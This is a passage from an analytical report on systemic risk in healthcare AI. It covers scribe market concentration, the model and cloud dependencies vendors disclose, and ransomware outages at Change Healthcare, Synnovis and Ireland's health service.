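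Market share also depends on whether it is measured by revenue or installations. A health system that pays for thousands of clinicians adds far more revenue than one running a small trial, but each may count as one installation. ThinkAndor ranks third in the Emory study and has no named share in Menlo's, so it may have many installations that bring in little revenue. Revenue shares also exclude free products, such as the scribe that Doximity, an online network for physicians, launched in 2025.

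National market shares may understate systemic risk because hospitals that share an EHR may also use the same AI vendor. A vendor with 10% of the national market could still supply most of the practices on a particular EHR or most of the hospitals in one city.

The US figures are also of little use for judging other countries' markets. NHS England's guidance on scribes lists what NHS organisations should check before buying one, but it doesn't record what they bought, so it can't supply the shares for a British HHI. The leading suppliers may differ between countries. PitchBook's *Healthtech AI Scribes* (2025) lists Tandem, a Swedish company, and Heidi, an Australian one, among the year's largest investments in scribe companies worldwide, and neither has a named share in Menlo's US data. Investment is a poor guide to sales, though, because a company may raise money long before it has many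 customers.

Market shares based on vendors' sales would leave out scribes that public providers develop themselves. Alberta Health Services, which runs hospitals across the Canadian province, deployed its own scribe, the forerunner of the open-source *Berta*. A fault in such a scribe could affect as many hospitals as a fault in a commercial product.

### Products that answer clinical questions

The published figures for question-answering and decision-support products don't add up to market shares. Most come from the vendors, and each vendor counts something different:

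| Product | Published figure |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 40% of US doctors use it daily, by its own estimate |
| Abridge's decision support | Over 300 health systems since April 2026 |
| Epic's chart summaries | Over 300 organisations |
| Epic's Best Care Choices, which shows how similar patients responded to treatments | Nearly 60 organisations |
| Epic's "look-alike" search for similar patients | 25,000 uses in a year |

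Abridge (2026) says its 300-plus health systems represent more than 250 million patients. Clinicians at these systems can use the tool even if they don't use Abridge's scribe. The figures for Epic's products come from Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

The number of organisations that have a tool can be a poor guide to how often clinicians use it. By early 2026, clinicians were opening Epic's chart summaries more than 16 million times a month, or roughly half a million times a day. The look-alike search averaged about 70 uses a day across all of Epic's customers.

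Anthropic, like OpenAI, sells directly to hospitals. It launched Claude for Healthcare for providers and insurers in January 2026, a week after OpenAI launched its healthcare tools, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*. Menlo's estimate of healthcare AI spending excludes general products such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as what vendors pay to use the underlying models, so it doesn't show how much of the sector depends on each model developer.

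Even complete sales data wouldn't give a clear HHI for these products, because their users overlap. A doctor might look up a drug in OpenEvidence, read Epic's summary of the patient's chart and ask Abridge's agent about the next test. Adding up each product's users would count that doctor three times. The overlap also provides some protection, because a doctor who already uses several tools has something to fall back on if one fails.

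Epic's next product, a model called Curiosity, could create a much larger shared dependence. Epic trained it on Cosmos, a database of records from more than 320 million patients, to predict events such as hospital readmissions and strokes. Twenty organisations are testing it, and Epic plans to build it into the EHR in March 2027 for every organisation that contributes data. Yale researchers tested it on 3,000 emergency patients with abdominal pain, and it was better than a conventional model at predicting which returning patients would need admission. The result is promising but covers only one condition, and Epic's sepsis model, which hospitals also received through the EHR, did poorly at Michigan Medicine.

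### Epic's entry into the scribe market

Epic's own scribe is the biggest change since the 2025 surveys. At least seven organisations were using it when Epic released it in February 2026, according to TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live*. The first was Group Health Cooperative of South Central Wisconsin, which helped develop it. By August, the scribe covered more than 70 specialties, and 11 health systems were using a version for bedside nurses.

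Those numbers don't show how many organisations use the scribe in total. Epic reports in *Real results right now* that more than 85% of its customers use Epic AI, but that figure covers all of Epic's AI features, including chart summaries and billing tools, so it doesn't measure the scribe's market share.

The number of hospitals that could easily add the scribe is much clearer. At the end of 2025, Epic had 43.7% of US acute care hospitals, up from 42.3% a year earlier, and 56.9% of hospital beds. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems*, which reports these KLAS figures, puts Oracle Health at 21.9% of hospitals, Meditech at 14.7%, TruBridge at 7.6%, Altera at 2.9% and smaller companies at a combined 9.2%. These shares give an HHI of about 2,670 to 2,760, so the EHR market is more concentrated than the scribe market was in 2025. If the HHI is calculated from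 beds instead, Epic's share alone contributes more than 3,200 points.

Epic is still gaining customers. Only two health systems with more than ten hospitals chose a new EHR for their whole organisation in 2025, and both picked Epic. Oracle lost a net 56 hospitals during the year, mostly to Epic.

Epic's scribe may lower the HHI at first, because a new competitor takes sales from the companies that now lead. Suppose that Epic wins a share of $e$ percentage points and the other vendors all shrink in proportion. Starting from an HHI of about 2,300, the new value is

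$$e^2 + \left(1-\frac{e}{100}\right)^2 \times 2{,}300$$

If Epic had a 19% share, the HHI would fall to about 1,870. It would return to 2,300 if Epic's share reached 37%, and rise to about 3,075 at 50%. If spending on scribes is proportional to hospital beds, Epic would reach 37% by winning about two thirds of what its EHR customers spend on scribes.

The early fall in the HHI would be a misleading sign of lower systemic risk. Hospitals that switched to Epic's scribe would rely on the same company for both records and notes, and they would still depend on Microsoft's technology.

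### Whether customers could leave

A market is contestable if firms can enter and customers can switch suppliers so cheaply that even a dominant supplier has to compete for business. There is good evidence that the scribe market was contestable in 2025. Sacra estimates that Abridge's annual revenue grew from $6 million in 2023 to about $100 million by May 2025. PitchBook counted $1.6 billion of venture capital investment in scribe companies in the first eight and a half months of 2025, matching the previous full-year record.

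Entering the market is also easy, at least on some EHRs. Suki reports that athenahealth's marketplace has 62 partners that sell ambient documentation, 40 of which have joined since January 2024. But few of these newcomers have won much business, and 29 of them had fewer than ten practices as customers.

Customers also seem willing to switch scribe vendors. In Menlo's survey, large health systems that used scribes were as likely to say they would switch within three years as to say they would stay. Outpatient providers put the likelihood of switching at 67%. Yap and colleagues attribute this to low switching costs and a growing view that scribes are much alike. Health systems have also become quicker at buying AI, taking 6.6 months on average, compared with 8 months for traditional IT.

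Interviews by KLAS Research suggest much more loyalty. Between 95% and 100% of the customers of four leading scribes said that the product was part of their long-term plans. The samples were small, with 14 to 32 organisations per product, and the questions differed between the two surveys. A hospital that plans to keep its scribe could still switch to a cheaper one. Neither survey shows how many customers have switched.

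Epic's control of the EHR is the main reason to doubt that the market will stay open to competition. Competing scribes have to connect to Epic's software to file notes, and Epic knows before they do how that software will change. Sacra reports that Abridge gave Epic an equity stake and a continuing share of its revenue, and that this kept Abridge's integration three to six months ahead of rivals such as Nabla and Ambience. Epic then launched a competing product. If Sacra is right, access to Epic was valuable enough for a leading vendor to give up part of its company.

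Epic also has a price advantage. HIT Consultant (2026) argues that a hospital already paying Epic for a similar tool has little reason to buy a separate scribe, which often costs millions of dollars. It also argues that a built-in tool is more secure because patient audio no longer goes to an outside cloud. The security argument is weak because Epic's scribe uses models in Microsoft's cloud.

KLAS interviewed 35 Epic customers after Epic announced its scribe in August 2025, before the product was available. Of these, 67% reacted positively, most planned to adopt it within two years, and most thought it would eventually be the only scribe they used (Pennic 2025, *KLAS Report*). Microsoft's customers were the most confident that they would switch completely to Epic's scribe, because Microsoft had helped develop it. All 35 had attended Epic's annual conference, so they may have been more enthusiastic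 than Epic's customers in general.

Early experience after the release was mixed. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems explore Epic's AI scribe*, Mount Nittany Health in Pennsylvania, which was paying "a couple hundred dollars per month per provider" for Microsoft's scribe, said it planned to use Epic's unless the price was too high. Other health systems couldn't switch because they had contracts with other vendors. Such contracts slow Epic's growth for now, but they would also make it harder for a hospital to leave a failing vendor quickly.

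Epic's advantage is probably greater in decision support than in note-taking. Menlo's respondents preferred to buy scribes and chart review tools from start-ups, but clinical decision support from their EHR company. A shared error in decision support could also do more harm than one in note-taking.

Large customers outside Epic's network may keep its rivals in business. Pennic (2026), in *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract*, reports that Abridge won a place on a US Department of Veterans Affairs contract in September 2026. The contract covers two record systems, neither of which is Epic's. Its total value exceeds Menlo's estimate for the entire scribe market in 2025, although Abridge may have to share that amount with other vendors.

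A contestable market is still little help during an outage. An unreliable vendor can lose customers to competitors over several years, but a hospital that takes 6.6 months to buy a new scribe can't replace a failed one the same day. It would need a second scribe already connected to its EHR. Some hospitals may have one anyway, since the KLAS interviews suggest that many will keep a specialist scribe alongside Epic's for fields that Epic's handles less well. The second scribe would be a useful backup only if it didn't depend on the same speech recognition, foundation model or cloud as the first.

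## What vendors disclose about their models and clouds

A hospital can identify some of the companies behind its scribe from the vendor's list of sub-processors, the outside companies that handle personal data for the vendor. European data protection law lets a vendor use sub-processors only with its customers' permission, which gives vendors that sell in Europe a reason to publish their lists. Other suppliers' names appear only in press releases, interviews and marketing pages.

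Tandem Health's *Sub-Processors* is one of the clearer lists. The Swedish scribe company names four outside suppliers: Microsoft Azure for cloud computing and AI models, ElevenLabs for speech recognition, Snowflake for storing and analysing usage data, and Intercom for customer support. Nabla names Google Cloud for hosting and Azure for speech recognition, but no supplier for the language model that writes the note.

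Abridge's trust centre, a website where customers can check its security, lists documents called "Data Service Vendors" and "Model Cards", but the public page names no suppliers. Its chief executive, Shiv Rao, said in Healthcare Brew's *Abridge lays out road map for all-in-one clinical platform* that Abridge would keep using models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic alongside its own.

Some vendors advertise their suppliers. Ambience Healthcare's *Ambience Ambient AI for Health Systems*, a listing in Microsoft's online marketplace, promotes the product's use of Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. Ambience Healthcare (2025) also announced a medical coding model it trained with OpenAI's fine-tuning technology. Suki's tools for summarising charts and answering questions run on Google's Vertex AI platform, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Suki launches patient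 summary and Q&A features in its AI assistant*.

The Australian company Heidi runs most of its work on its own models, as Computer Weekly's *Aussie AI health-tech Heidi aims to cure clinical burnout* reported. It hosts its service on Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to *How Heidi Health is leveraging GenAI to transform the global healthcare industry*, a write-up of a 2025 conference talk. Heidi told the American Psychiatric Association (2025) that it had fine-tuned its speech recognition on medical vocabulary, but did not say who built the original model. Heidi's *Privacy Policy* (2026) refers readers to a public list of its AI providers.

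The two largest technology companies in the market own much of what they use. Microsoft's *Transparency whitepaper* describes Dragon Copilot's speech recognition, note generation and other generative features, and refers to Azure OpenAI's content filters. The product runs on Azure, according to a Microsoft brochure. Oracle's EHR runs on Oracle's own cloud, according to *World's most advanced AI agent delivers life-changing value for doctors and patients*. Fierce Healthcare's *Oracle ramps up agentic AI for healthcare* reports that Oracle's patient portal uses OpenAI's technology, but that doesn't show which model Oracle uses to write clinicians' notes.

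The table below covers nine vendors. "Not disclosed" means the vendor's public statement omits the name, and "not identified" means other documents may give it.

| Vendor | Language model | Speech recognition | Cloud | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Azure OpenAI, version not disclosed | Its own | Azure | Microsoft, undated; Microsoft, March 2025 |
| Epic | Several through Azure, names not disclosed | Microsoft's Dragon, as planned in 2025 | Azure for the models | Fierce Healthcare, August 2025; Fierce Healthcare, February 2026 |
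| Abridge | Its own, OpenAI, Anthropic | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Healthcare Brew, June 2026; Abridge, late 2026 |
| Ambience | OpenAI through Azure | Not identified | Azure for the models | Ambience Healthcare, May 2025; Ambience Healthcare, September 2025 |
| Suki | Several, including models on Google's Vertex AI | Not identified | Google Cloud for summaries and questions | Fierce Healthcare, December 2024 |
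| Nabla | Not disclosed | Azure | Google Cloud | Nabla, late 2026 |
| Heidi | Mostly its own, with Anthropic's Claude for complex reasoning | Fine-tuned model, original developer not identified | AWS | American Psychiatric Association, July 2025; *How Heidi Health is leveraging GenAI*, 2025; Computer Weekly, April 2026 |
| Tandem | Several through Azure, names not disclosed | ElevenLabs | Azure | Tandem Health, undated |
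| Oracle Health | Not identified for the scribe | Not identified | Oracle's own, for the EHR | *World's most advanced AI agent*, October 2024 |

Azure appears in five of the nine rows, and three of the vendors in those rows (Microsoft, Ambience and Nabla) had about half of US scribe revenue in 2025 by Menlo's estimate. But the five vendors don't all use Azure for the same things. Nabla uses it only for speech recognition, while Tandem uses it for hosting and models as well. The entries span about two years, so some arrangements may have changed.

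### Epic and Microsoft

In August 2025, Epic announced plans to rely on Microsoft, a competitor, for transcription in its scribe, but the arrangement may not have been settled by then. Fierce Healthcare quoted Microsoft as saying only that the companies were working together "to explore" how to bring Microsoft's Dragon into Epic's product. When the scribe went live in February 2026, an Epic spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare that Epic was still working with Microsoft and used "a variety of different models through the Microsoft Azure platform". This is good evidence that the scribe depends on Azure, but the evidence that it depends on Dragon is weaker because it comes from plans made before the release.

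Suppose three hospitals use Epic's EHR. The first has Dragon Copilot, the second has Epic's scribe and the third has Ambience. If Dragon's speech recognition fails, the first hospital loses its scribe and the second probably does too. If an OpenAI model on Azure starts making a new kind of mistake, the first and third may get worse notes, while the second is affected only if Epic uses that model. If all three vendors run in the same Azure region (a group of data centres in one area) and that region goes down, all three hospitals could lose their scribes.

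Epic lets its customers use other companies' scribes, so a hospital could keep one as a backup, though the table suggests that some would be better backups than others. Ambience depends on Azure, as Epic's own scribe does. Nabla hosts its service with Google, but an Azure failure could still stop it from transcribing visits. Heidi's service runs on AWS, so it looks more independent of Epic's, but it could file notes in Epic's EHR only if the EHR was working.

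Scribe technology also reaches clinicians under other companies' brands. AWS sells HealthScribe, a ready-made service for documenting visits, and names 3M's health information business and the health software company Netsmart as customers building on it. Zoom agreed in 2024 to use Suki's technology for clinical notes, according to MobiHealthNews' *Suki partners with Google Cloud to enhance AI-enabled voice tool*. A fault at Suki could therefore affect clinicians whose employers have no contract with it.

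### What a sub-processor list leaves out

Sub-processor lists exist to protect privacy, so they name the companies that receive personal data. They aren't designed to show what would happen if one of those companies failed.

The disclosures leave out each supplier's share of the work. Tandem's list, for example, doesn't show how many notes depend on each AI model the company gets through Azure. Heidi has said that more than 80% of its workloads run on its own models, but a figure like this can understate a vendor's dependence on outside models. If a scribe takes five steps to write each note and sends one of them to an outside model, the vendor could truthfully say that it handles 80% of the work itself, yet it couldn't finish a single note if the outside model failed. Computer Weekly reported that Heidi uses Claude mainly in Heidi Evidence, a tool for looking up clinical research, and in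 developing new features, so Heidi's scribe may well keep working without Claude.

Most lists also don't show whether a second supplier can take over immediately. Two speech recognition companies on a list could be backups for each other, or one could handle English and the other French. *Subprocessors* (2026), from the small scribe vendor Aduvera, is unusually informative. Aduvera normally uses Google's us-central1 region but can send some failed transcriptions to a Google service that isn't tied to one region, which could help during a regional failure. However, all four entries on the list, covering hosting, AI models, sign-in and monitoring, are Google services, with no alternative provider listed.

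The model version is usually missing as well. Google Cloud says that the documentation company DeliverHealth uses Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash to process 150,000 hours of medical audio a month. Neither Tandem's list nor Nabla's is that specific. A vendor can switch to another version from the same supplier without changing its list. Microsoft compares new models with existing ones before adding them to Dragon Copilot, but a hospital couldn't tell from a list when a new model was added.

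A version change can make a large difference. *Early Access Impact Results from OpenAI's GPT-5.5* (Asawa, Sanders and Gupta, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.2 in Abridge's clinical decision support tool. GPT-5.5 did 25% better, in relative terms, at covering the points doctors wanted in an answer, and its answers were 30% less wordy. The comparison comes from an OpenAI launch partner, which had an interest in a good result. A sub-processor list would not have disclosed the version change, because it would have shown "OpenAI" both before and after.

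Sub-processor lists often describe locations too loosely to show which vendors would fail together. The *Sub-processor list* of Nuance, Microsoft's speech recognition company, gives Azure's hosting locations as Australia, Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States "and/or" France. Tandem specifies only Microsoft data centres in the EU. Nabla is more precise and places its American data in Google's "Central Region". That may be the region Aduvera uses, in which case one regional failure could stop the scribes of two unrelated companies.

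Small suppliers can matter as much as large ones. Tandem Health's *Trust Centre* lists seven outside suppliers, three more than its legal page. One of the extra three is Auth0, which checks users' identities when they log in. If Auth0 failed, clinicians might be unable to open Tandem's scribe even though the speech recognition and language models were working. A regulator relying on the legal page would miss this dependence.

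Suppliers also have their own suppliers. StackPosture's *Anthropic subprocessors* (2026), a third-party copy of Anthropic's June 2026 list, shows that Anthropic relies on Google Cloud, AWS and Azure for computing and on Cloudflare for routing traffic. A scribe vendor that buys directly from Anthropic might list only Anthropic as a supplier. If several vendors did so, Cloudflare could be a common point of failure without appearing on any of their lists.

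Vendors can use the same model without sending data to its developer. OpenAI released a speech recognition model called Whisper that anyone can download and run. A vendor that runs Whisper on its own servers sends no recordings to OpenAI, so it has no privacy reason to list OpenAI as a sub-processor. An OpenAI outage wouldn't affect such a vendor, but if Whisper tends to mishear a word, the same error could appear in the notes of every product built on it. A complete set of sub-processor lists would therefore be more useful for predicting outages than for predicting shared errors.

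Customers have limited power to act on what vendors disclose. Under Nabla's *Data Protection Agreement* (2024), a client has ten days to object to a new sub-processor, and only on grounds of personal data protection. A hospital couldn't object just because its backup scribe already relied on the same company. If it had valid grounds, either side could end the contract with a month's notice, which is much less time than health systems typically take to buy a new AI product.

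Buyers don't always ask about suppliers. In July 2025, the American Psychiatric Association sent 31 scribe developers eight questions on topics including privacy, accuracy, integration and price. None was about which companies supplied the models or what would happen if one became unavailable. One developer, Heidi, said in its reply that it had privacy agreements with all its sub-processors, but didn't name them.

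### Whether dependence is falling

Heidi is the best evidence that scribe vendors are becoming less dependent on outside models. It started with off-the-shelf foundation models, then switched to building its own because the originals were slow, increasingly expensive and poorly suited to clinical work. To check whether its own models are better, Heidi has its doctors compare pairs of outputs without knowing which model produced each one.

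ZenML's *AI-powered clinical documentation with multi-region healthcare compliance* describes how Heidi uses one AWS service, Amazon Bedrock, to get ready-made models quickly and another, EKS, to run models it controls. A large enough AWS failure could stop both. Heidi also uses Anthropic's Claude to generate artificial training data for its own models, so they may inherit Claude's mistakes.

Heidi also plans to remove the need for the cloud by selling hospitals a physical server with all of Heidi's software installed. One hospital's server could then fail without affecting other hospitals. But a faulty update from Heidi could still reach every hospital unless they installed updates at different times.

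Abridge is at an earlier stage. In June 2026, it announced that it was working with the chip company NVIDIA on a foundation model for clinical conversations (Abridge, 2026). Abridge will start from Nemotron, a family of NVIDIA models whose training data and weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does) are available to other companies. It will train the model further on de-identified clinical data.

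A vendor that holds a copy of a model's weights can keep using that version even if the developer replaces or withdraws it, so Abridge would be better protected against both. It would still need somewhere to run the model, and any other vendor that built on Nemotron could make some of the same errors.

Abridge was also finding new uses for OpenAI's models. Seven weeks before the NVIDIA announcement, Asawa and colleagues reported that GPT-5.5 had made the biggest difference in clinical decision support and had sped up Abridge's development plans. Heidi uses Claude for complex reasoning in its research tool. Vendors may be moving routine note-taking to their own models while using the newest outside models to answer clinical questions. They would then depend most on outside companies for the tasks where a wrong answer could do the most harm. This pattern is tentative because it is based on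 only two vendors, and Abridge also tested GPT-5.5 for writing notes.

Using several models doesn't necessarily reduce dependence either. Suppose that each of three models is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year, and that they fail independently. If $q$ is that probability, the chance that a scribe can't write a note is

$$1-(1-q)^3 \approx 3q$$

if each model does a different part of the job, and $q^3$ if any of them can do the whole job. The first arrangement is unavailable for about 26 hours a year, three times as long as a scribe that needs only one model. The second is almost never unavailable. But if all three models run in one cloud that is itself down 0.1% of the time, even the second arrangement is unavailable for about nine hours a year.

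Abridge and Heidi, as publicly described, are closer to the first arrangement. Abridge uses its own models for many features and foundation models for others, and Heidi reserves Claude for particular tasks. Epic hasn't explained whether its models can replace one another. If they can, Epic has some protection when one model fails, but it would still depend on Azure to reach the others.

Even a suitable replacement model may need preparation. Asawa and colleagues found that when they adjusted the instructions or search tools for GPT-5.2, improving one aspect of its answers often worsened another. Instructions written for one model may therefore work poorly with another. Abridge tests new models against a large set of criteria written by doctors before releasing them to customers. A vendor that follows the same practice would need to test its backup model before an emergency, and repeat the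 tests whenever either model changed.

Health systems can also build their own scribes. *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (Vaid, Weldon and colleagues, 2026) describes the Alberta Health Services scribe and Berta, its open-source counterpart. Overlapping teams developed the two in parallel. They share a design and some code but are maintained separately. In a nine-month pilot from November 2024, 197 emergency physicians used the Alberta scribe for 21,548 sessions. It later opened to other departments, and by August 2026 it was handling about 25,000 sessions a month.

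The pilot ran an adapted version of Whisper for speech recognition and OpenAI's GPT-4o for writing notes, both inside Alberta's account with Snowflake, a cloud data company. The scribe now mainly uses Anthropic's Claude. Vaid and colleagues report that the switch required only a change of settings. This is the clearest example of a health system replacing its model supplier while keeping its scribe, but the change was planned, so it doesn't show how quickly Alberta could switch in an emergency.

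Alberta built its own scribe, which freed it from commercial scribe vendors. The scribe cost less than $30 per physician per month to run, excluding staff costs, compared with $99 to more than $600 for commercial products. Alberta still depends on Snowflake and, for most notes, on Anthropic. It also depends heavily on one developer, who has done most of the setup and maintenance, and Vaid and colleagues acknowledge this as a risk.

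The scribe does not connect directly to Alberta's Epic EHR, so physicians have to copy and paste their notes. During an EHR outage, though, they could presumably keep drafting notes and file them later.

Berta can run without cloud suppliers by using downloadable speech and language models on a hospital's own computers. There's little sign that hospitals are doing this. Vaid and colleagues knew of no other organisation with a sustained deployment by October 2026, and no outsider had contributed code. The original software took about 13 person-months of engineering, and privacy and governance reviews largely determined how fast Alberta could introduce it. A hospital therefore couldn't set up Berta for the first time on the day its commercial scribe failed.

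### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Legal restrictions can stop an upstream supplier from providing a product. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the episode.

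The withdrawal isn't evidence that any clinical product stopped working. Abridge, Heidi and Alberta Health Services have all named Anthropic as a supplier, but the disclosures described above don't specify which Claude versions they were using in June. A product that ran on one of Anthropic's less advanced models may have been unaffected. Alberta's scribe was used for 25,000 sessions in August, after the models returned, but that figure doesn't show whether service was disrupted in June.

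Renting the same model through several clouds protects well against a cloud failure, but little against an order that applies to the model's developer. In this case, a vendor that held the weights of a suitable model could have carried on as usual. One that relied on a withdrawn model would have needed an alternative it had already tested and its customers' approval of the new supplier. Under terms like Nabla's, the ten-day objection period alone would have taken up more than half of the 19 days. Vendors could avoid that delay by getting a backup supplier approved in advance.

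Having accounts with both OpenAI and Anthropic is a sensible precaution, but both companies are under US jurisdiction. Lawfare reported that OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Restricting a new model was less disruptive than withdrawing one that customers already used, but a future order could cover both companies at once. Vendors outside the United States that rely on American models could face the same problem, even if they store patients' data in Europe.

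## Case studies of ransomware in health care

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation out of its systems until it pays the attackers. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay counted 374 ransomware attacks on US healthcare providers between 2016 and 2021. The attacks exposed the health information of 42 million patients, according to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*. In February 2024, a single attack on a supplier, Change Healthcare, exposed the data of more than four times as many people.

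### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare carries information and payments between US providers, pharmacies and health insurers. As a clearinghouse, it collects claims from providers and sends each one to the right insurer. It also checks patients' insurance cover and processes prescriptions. According to the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness*, it performs more than 100 critical functions and handles 15 billion transactions a year, which touch one in three patient records. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, also runs a large health insurer.

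UnitedHealth's chief executive described the attack to a Senate committee (Witty (2024), in *Testimony of Andrew Witty*). On 12 February, criminals used stolen login details to enter a remote access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication. They moved through Change's systems, copied data, and encrypted the systems on 21 February. UnitedHealth didn't yet know how the attackers had got in, so it disconnected Change's data centres as a precaution. This caused part of the outage, and Witty called the shutdown "extremely disruptive". He said there was no evidence that the malware had spread beyond Change.

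Pharmacists had to submit claims by hand. Hospitals struggled to confirm patients' insurance or get insurers' approval for treatment, and they stopped receiving much of their income.

Some services came back much sooner than others. By 7 March, 15 days after the shutdown, 99% of the affected pharmacies could process claims again. Medical claims across the country were close to normal by 1 May, ten weeks after the attack, partly because providers had found other ways to submit them. Change's own payment processing was still at 86% of its earlier level. UnitedHealth had paid a $22 million ransom (Southwick, 2024) but still had to replace thousands of laptops and rebuild Change's data centre network.

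The American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals’ Finances* (2024) reports a survey from the third week of the outage. The association invited every US hospital, and nearly 1,000 responded, about 15% of the hospitals counted in the Emory study. Of the respondents, 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported a direct effect on patient care. Nearly 40% said that patients had difficulty getting care because insurers' approvals were delayed.

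About 27% of the hospitals surveyed had more than half their revenue disrupted. The association's later summary gives 33%, but in the original results this was a share of only the 82% that reported cash flow problems. The summary also says that 60% needed two weeks to three months to return to normal once Change was fully working. This must have been a forecast, because the hospitals answered while Change was still down.

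The hospitals with the worst problems had the most reason to answer the survey, and the association was asking the government for help at the time. The survey is still good evidence of a national disruption, but it didn't measure how many patients were harmed.

The official count of people affected took much longer to settle. In July 2024, Change's first report to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave a figure of 500, the minimum for a public listing, according to HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions*. By August 2025, the department's website showed 192.7 million, more than half the US population, and UnitedHealth called that total final (NTD's *Hack at UnitedHealth’s Tech Unit Impacted 192.7 Million People*).

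### Why competitors and regulators weren't ready

Change had competitors, and UnitedHealth sent them as much of its traffic as it could. But 67% of the hospitals in the survey found it difficult or very difficult to switch clearinghouses. Most had found a workaround, but 81% said theirs was only somewhat successful and 11% said it hadn't worked.

The main obstacle was probably the work of connecting new customers, rather than a shortage of computing capacity. For each provider, a clearinghouse has to set up and test connections to the provider's billing software and to the insurers it bills. A competitor that could easily take on a few new customers a week suddenly received requests from a large part of the country. The hospital association observed that the damage depended partly on how much cash a hospital had and whether it already used a second vendor.

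Change's market share would have been a poor measure of the risk. Witty said the company processed about 6% of all payments, which would add only 36 points to that market's HHI. But the company was far more important for other functions, and many providers used it for several of them. A regulator would have needed to examine each function separately and then find out which providers had no alternative.

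The federal relief programme suggests that the government lacked this information. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. It offered early Medicare payments only to providers that applied and declared that the attack had disrupted their claims. By June 2024, it had paid more than $2.55 billion to hospitals and similar institutions and $717 million to doctors and other suppliers (CMS, 2024).

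University of Minnesota researchers later compared these payments with the Medicare revenue of nearly 4,400 hospitals. McDill (2025), in *New study reveals overpayments and underparticipation in federal relief program*, reports that only 11% of them received money. The recipients' Medicare revenue had fallen by an average of 66% in the first six weeks from the same weeks a year earlier. More than 300 other hospitals lost a comparable amount or more but received nothing. These hospitals were more likely to be rural or independent.

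The payments also matched losses poorly, because CMS based them on 30 days of a provider's usual Medicare income regardless of what the provider had lost. Asser (2025), in *CMS Overpaid Many Hospitals After Change Healthcare Cyberattack, While Hundreds Missed Out*, reports that the median hospital received $314,302 more than it lost, while about a third of the funded hospitals lost more than they received. Much of the missing revenue was only delayed. At the 476 acute care hospitals that received relief, revenue rose above 2023 levels in April and May (Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare cyberattack relief funding lacked consistency*).

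The researchers recommended using real-time administrative data to find disrupted providers. CMS is well placed to do this for Medicare because its own records will show a sudden drop in claims from a hospital that can't send them. This method wouldn't reveal which hospitals depended on a supplier before it failed.

UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion to providers by 26 April, but Witty admitted that some early estimates of what providers needed were too low because of the company's "lack of visibility into their claims flow".

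HHS had authority over Change as a company that handled patient data. Its investigation focused on whether data had been breached and whether Change and UnitedHealth had followed the privacy and security rules. That process produced a count of people whose data the attackers may have taken, but it wasn't designed to identify hospitals that couldn't bill. The American Hospital Association told Congress in March 2024 that the administration had few ways to help, partly because it hadn't declared a public health emergency.

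### Synnovis and Ireland's health service

Change's failure mostly disrupted administration, but the ransomware attack on Synnovis in June 2024 affected treatment much more directly. Synnovis tests blood and other samples for hospitals in south-east London, and when the attack disabled its systems, doctors had to wait longer for results or do without them. NHS England counted more than 10,000 postponed outpatient appointments and about 1,700 postponed procedures at the two worst-affected hospital trusts.

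*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of 170 incidents of patient harm from cancelled transfusions and surgery, and one confirmed death. The patient died at King's College Hospital, whose investigation listed a long wait for a blood test result among several contributing factors. The attack therefore contributed to the death, but the patient might have died without it.

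Synnovis served part of London, whereas Change Healthcare served the whole United States. A regulator that ranked suppliers by number of customers would put Synnovis far below Change, even though an interruption to blood testing is more immediately dangerous than an interruption to insurance claims.

In May 2021, a ransomware attack on Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) affected patient care and most of the country's public health system. The HSE runs that system and also supplies shared technology to its hospitals, so it is both a provider and a common supplier. It shut down its computer systems nationwide, and many of the neighbouring hospitals that might have taken extra patients lost the same systems. The attackers handed over a decryption key about a week later, but restoring everything still took around four months.

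Straw and colleagues describe an Irish report on five cancer patients whose radiotherapy the attack interrupted. Radiotherapy delivers a planned dose over many sessions, and a gap can give surviving tumour cells time to multiply. Five cases can show how a computer failure could make cancer treatment less effective, but they can't show how often that happened.

### Deaths at attacked hospitals

The hospital association concluded from the Change attack that attacking a critical supplier can be even more devastating than attacking hospitals directly. That is plausible for finances and data, but the best evidence on deaths comes from attacks on hospitals. As of December 2025, the Minnesota researchers had not yet studied how the Change attack affected clinical care.

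Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, linked a database of ransomware attacks on hospitals to Medicare claims. According to the published abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), the number of patients fell by 17–24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, the in-hospital death rate rose by 34–38%.

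The working paper gives the details of the method. It covered 74 attacks on 163 hospitals from 2016 to 2021 and compared them with other hospitals in the same state, leaving out near neighbours that might have taken in extra patients. For deaths, the comparison was

$$\text{effect} = (A_1 - A_0) - (C_1 - C_0)$$

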